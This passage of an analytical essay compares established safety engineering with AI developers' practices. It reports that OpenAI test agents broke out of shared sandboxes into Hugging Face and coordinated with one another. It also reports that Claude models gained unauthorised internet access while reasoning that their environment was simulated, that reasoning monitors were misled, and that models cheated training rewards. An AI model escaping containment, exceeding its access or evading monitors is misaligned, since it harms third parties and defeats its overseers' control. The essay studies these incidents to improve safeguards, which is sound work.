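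Airlines and other operators want to use their existing safety management for AI. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) recommends bringing AI under the same risk management, assurance and safety culture as everything else, rather than treating it as a separate safety discipline. But the National Academies call for "a new engineering discipline" that combines machine learning with systems engineering. The two positions are compatible, because the forum discussed how organisations use AI in their operations, while the National Academies discussed how engineers build it into machines.

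### The gap the National Academies found

George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for error rates of 10⁻⁹. The figures aren't directly comparable, because researchers usually count wrong answers per image and aviation engineers count catastrophic failures per flight hour. Pai's taxiway network could miss one image in ten and still meet its target, although the target was not a demanding one.

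The National Academies committee attributes the gap partly to differences in norms, governance and culture between the machine learning and safety engineering communities. Machine learning researchers usually assume the data already exist and try to improve the average score, while safety engineers start from the hazards and specify which data to collect.

Researchers also tend to evaluate the model rather than the whole machine. The committee calls this learner-centric evaluation, and the forklift detector's miss rate on 10,000 images is an example. An application-centric evaluation would measure serious collisions in the aisles, with the brakes, scanner and staff included. The National Academies describe methods for application-centric evaluation as "largely a green field".

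Even for the model alone, most research has covered performance in expected conditions. Researchers have recently paid more attention to slightly altered conditions, such as a dusty lens, but have done little work on how a system recovers from something nobody predicted. Overall, the committee found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. They rely on statistical assumptions that give little weight to rare events, and they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

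The committee's main remedy is to divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each, stricter where a mistake would do more harm. Developers can estimate the cost of a target from a learning curve, which shows how the error rate falls as the training set grows. These curves often follow a rule of the form

*E* = *a* *n*⁻ᵇ,

where *E* is the error rate, *n* is the number of training images, and *a* and *b* come from early experiments. Suppose that *b* is 0.5 for the forklift's detector, which misses 1 encounter in 100 after training on 200,000 images. To reduce its misses to 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the present rate, the developers would need 100² = 10,000 times as many images, or 2 billion. That would still not meet the limit of 1 in 25,000. The committee therefore treats the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data and the cost of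 dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. For the forklift, a scanner is much cheaper than 2 billion images.

The committee also wants a separate team to verify the system, using its own data and its own data requirements. It suggests having several teams write requirements independently and treating good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to be careful, because their students worked separately and still overlooked the same cases. Three teams could agree on a list of postures that leaves out a person lying on the floor. Disagreement between teams may be more useful, since it points to something at least one of them missed.

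The study, funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for funding research on AI risk, describes the field at the end of 2024. The committee wrote that large language models were not yet ready for safety-critical applications. It recommended that regulators stop relying on investigations after accidents and require manufacturers to show that a system is safe before it is widely used. Such a rule would not have covered the laboratory accidents of 2026, which happened during tests, mostly of models that the companies hadn't released. The committee also proposed something that fits those accidents better, a review similar to that of the boards that oversee experiments on human subjects, which examine the plan before the work starts and again as it develops.

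### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). About 700 of them joined the attack.

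OpenAI had tested its sandboxes and believed that they kept the agents offline and separate from one another, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that these assumptions failed. The sandboxes shared an internal service, so this was a common-cause failure, in which one weakness could defeat many sandboxes at once.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses for customers. It runs such tests with reduced safeguards to find out what a model can do. That justifies removing filters that make the model refuse, but not leaving out monitoring, because a monitor that only watches and raises alarms doesn't hide the model's abilities. OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved them using what it learned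 from the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of what the monitors it had in July would have caught.

Some of the test tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that couldn't finish their task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. A hazard analysis could have identified this risk in advance by covering what an agent will do when it has no legitimate way to succeed.

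OpenAI also had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several and failed to act on others. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. They had the damaged service repaired, and the tests resumed within days. AECL made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it replaced a microswitch and treated the problem as solved.

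OpenAI has since introduced stronger isolation controls, meant to prevent a single compromised service from opening a path to the internet. It now requires monitoring whenever models of a certain capability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. New rules set out when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists regular automated security tests and a more centralised incident response.

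These are recognisable safety engineering measures, but outsiders have not confirmed that they work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, explains that the agreement covered the agents' behaviour but not whether the safeguards or planned repairs were effective. The investigators took no payment, and the full report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public still has only OpenAI's account of why its safeguards failed.

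METR has called for independent investigators to examine root causes as well. The investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

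### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

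Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and had needed several. One missing layer was a procedure for verifying that an environment was sealed. A simple check for an internet connection before each test would have been equivalent to the proof tests that reveal failed relays. The January incident suggests that mistakes in sealing an environment could go unnoticed for about six months.

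Anthropic now requires that check before every evaluation. Partners must also state what is in and out of scope, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor the test as it runs. If a model appears to be trying to leave its environment, a new program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

These measures don't cover every case, because verifying isolation doesn't help when a test is meant to be online. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also describes the incident.

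Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million and found no others of similar severity. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that in testing, a claim based on counting failures is only as reliable as the method for finding them, and the same is true of these searches.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

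The same assessment tested whether the company's monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's mistaken argument that nothing was real also misled them. Such monitors therefore do not provide protection that is independent of the model's reasoning.

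Anthropic's best example of change control came before it knew of any of these incidents. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be recertified before further use. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, some for broken tasks and others because a model could earn rewards by cheating. However, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the process did not cover the outside evaluations where the incidents happened.

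### Uptake, practice by practice

Independent review of general-purpose models existed before 2026, but developers chose whether to have it. METR and an internal team reviewed an early risk report by Anthropic and agreed with its assessment of the level of risk, but questioned some of the argument and evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested the company's safeguards.

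| Practice | Makers of regulated products | Developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Established: sector standards expect it (National Academies), though Uber's was inadequate (NTSB) | Partial: company frameworks showed no systematic method in 2025 (Mylius) |
| Numerical safety targets | Mixed: common in aviation (Pai), but missing for the learned parts of Level 3 cars (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*) | Absent: Anthropic's safety case rates a risk as "low" without a figure (*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*) |
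| Independent protection | Mixed: the FDA required an interlock on the Therac-25 (Leveson and Turner), but Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking (NTSB) | Recent: Anthropic relied largely on one layer in evaluations until July 2026 (Anthropic) |
| Independent assessment | Established, but early for aircraft and late for cars (National Academies) | Voluntary, with the scope agreed with the developer (Greenblatt) |
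| Change control | Established: most sectors require new tests and certification after changes (National Academies) | Partial: Anthropic froze and recertified its training environments in April 2026 (Anthropic) |
| Incident reporting | Established for accidents (NTSB), weak for gradual decline (*AEGIS*) | Partial: OpenAI published a detailed account but had not escalated early warnings (OpenAI) |

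The right-hand column is based mostly on two companies that publish a lot about their own failures, so it may make other developers look better than they are. It also shows only whether a practice exists, not how well it works. In the middle column, "established" covers both careful manufacturers and those that do the minimum.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems in areas such as data governance, cybersecurity and quality management. These duties would have applied directly to AI safety components in machinery, including the forklift's detector. In May 2026, lawmakers agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempted machinery and its AI safety components from direct application of these duties. The Omnibus is now in force, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write the safeguards into the Machinery Regulation through secondary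 legislation.

Supporters argue that this avoids duplication. Machinery makers lobbied for simpler rules, saying they would make Europe more competitive. Safety is also a reasonable argument, because a forklift's risk depends on its brakes, speed and aisles as much as on its detector. Developers derived the limit of 1 miss in 25,000 from the whole vehicle, and a single regime for the whole vehicle makes it easier to check how the parts fit together. The National Academies also recommend harmonising general AI standards with sector standards.

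The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties for AI until the Commission adds them. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't require. The confederation also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". Its example is a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, and whose records don't show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

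The confederation describes the period before August 2028 as a two-year limbo. The gap may be smaller than that suggests, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would not have had to meet them before then. The confederation's concern about content is stronger, since nobody yet knows which duties will still apply after the transfer.

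Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, companies must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring severe risks, and must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains these requirements and notes how they reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Clear responsibility might have helped OpenAI in May, when the people who saw the warning signs could not stop the tests. The Code's commitment on responsibility doesn't provide an assessor from outside the company.

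Illinois SB 315 addresses independent audits. How useful these audits are will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may examine, both of which were weak points of the outside investigation at OpenAI.

A federal agreement has a similar aim but no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month.

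Earlier in September, Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI's first assessors are limited in whom they may question and what they may publish. For a separate investigation of its own incidents, Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. That agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. As written, these terms are closer to an accident investigation than the week of events that OpenAI opened to METR. But METR still needed Anthropic's permission, whereas the NTSB did not need Uber's to investigate in Tempe.

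### Were known lessons ignored?

The evidence that AI developers failed to adopt these practices is strongest for independent protection. Leveson and Turner warned against relying on a single safeguard in 1993, and Anthropic found itself doing so in 2026. Proof tests and near-miss reports are just as old. None of these practices requires understanding what happens inside a neural network, so the novelty of the technology is a poor excuse for omitting them.

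Ignorance only partly explains why AI developers have not fully adopted these practices. Khlaaf found in 2023 that AI researchers were borrowing methods from safety engineering but overlooking the conditions for using them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2024 workshop of 30 specialists, concludes that academics already have techniques for some of the problems, but that these have not had the "cut-through" to become regular practice. Ignorance is also too simple an explanation for OpenAI's sandboxes, which the company had tested. OpenAI knew the lesson about isolation and applied it to each sandbox, but paid too little attention to what the sandboxes shared.

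Some people would judge learned systems by their results rather than by how developers built them. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like in pixels, so a process that starts from a specification will always be incomplete for the forklift's detector. On this view, Waymo's record of far fewer injury crashes is better evidence of safety than a complete set of development documents would be. The argument is persuasive for cars, which travel millions of miles and can be compared with human drivers, but less so where harm is rare or hard to trace. No one has a comparable baseline for a swarm of agents that breaks into another company, and the people harmed by the first bad results never agreed to supply the data.

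Another objection is that functional safety is the wrong model for general-purpose systems. Khlaaf's point about the missing operational design domain supports it, and the 2026 incidents add a further reason. Steam doesn't look for the scanner's weak spot, but an agent can search for gaps in its containment. Suppose that each agent has a chance of only 1 in 1,000 of finding a gap. With 1,200 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

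1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If the agent that finds a gap can tell the others, they can all use it. A more capable model would also be more likely to succeed on each attempt, so no test result would stay valid for long. Computer security is a better source of methods for this problem than tables of failure rates because it assumes an intelligent opponent.

The objection is strong against safety integrity levels, which need a stable failure rate, but weaker against the rest of the practice. Even without one, engineers can check that a barrier exists, add a second one that doesn't share its weaknesses, and decide in advance who may stop a test. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted measures of this kind after their incidents, which suggests that the companies found them applicable.

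AI developers can also reply that the older field was slow, and that a company that reorganises its testing within weeks of an accident is quick by comparison. Two years after HSE's guidelines, Brazendale and Lloyd still called British industry's knowledge and use of suitable software techniques "sporadic", and the IEC did not finish the first edition of its standard until 2000.

AI developers compare less favourably when we consider their starting point. Engineers in the 1980s had to work out what the practice should be while they were already installing the computers, whereas AI developers could start with the published standard and the accident reports behind it. AI developers also replace their models several times a year, so a delay as long as one generation of chemical plant equipment would span dozens of generations of models.
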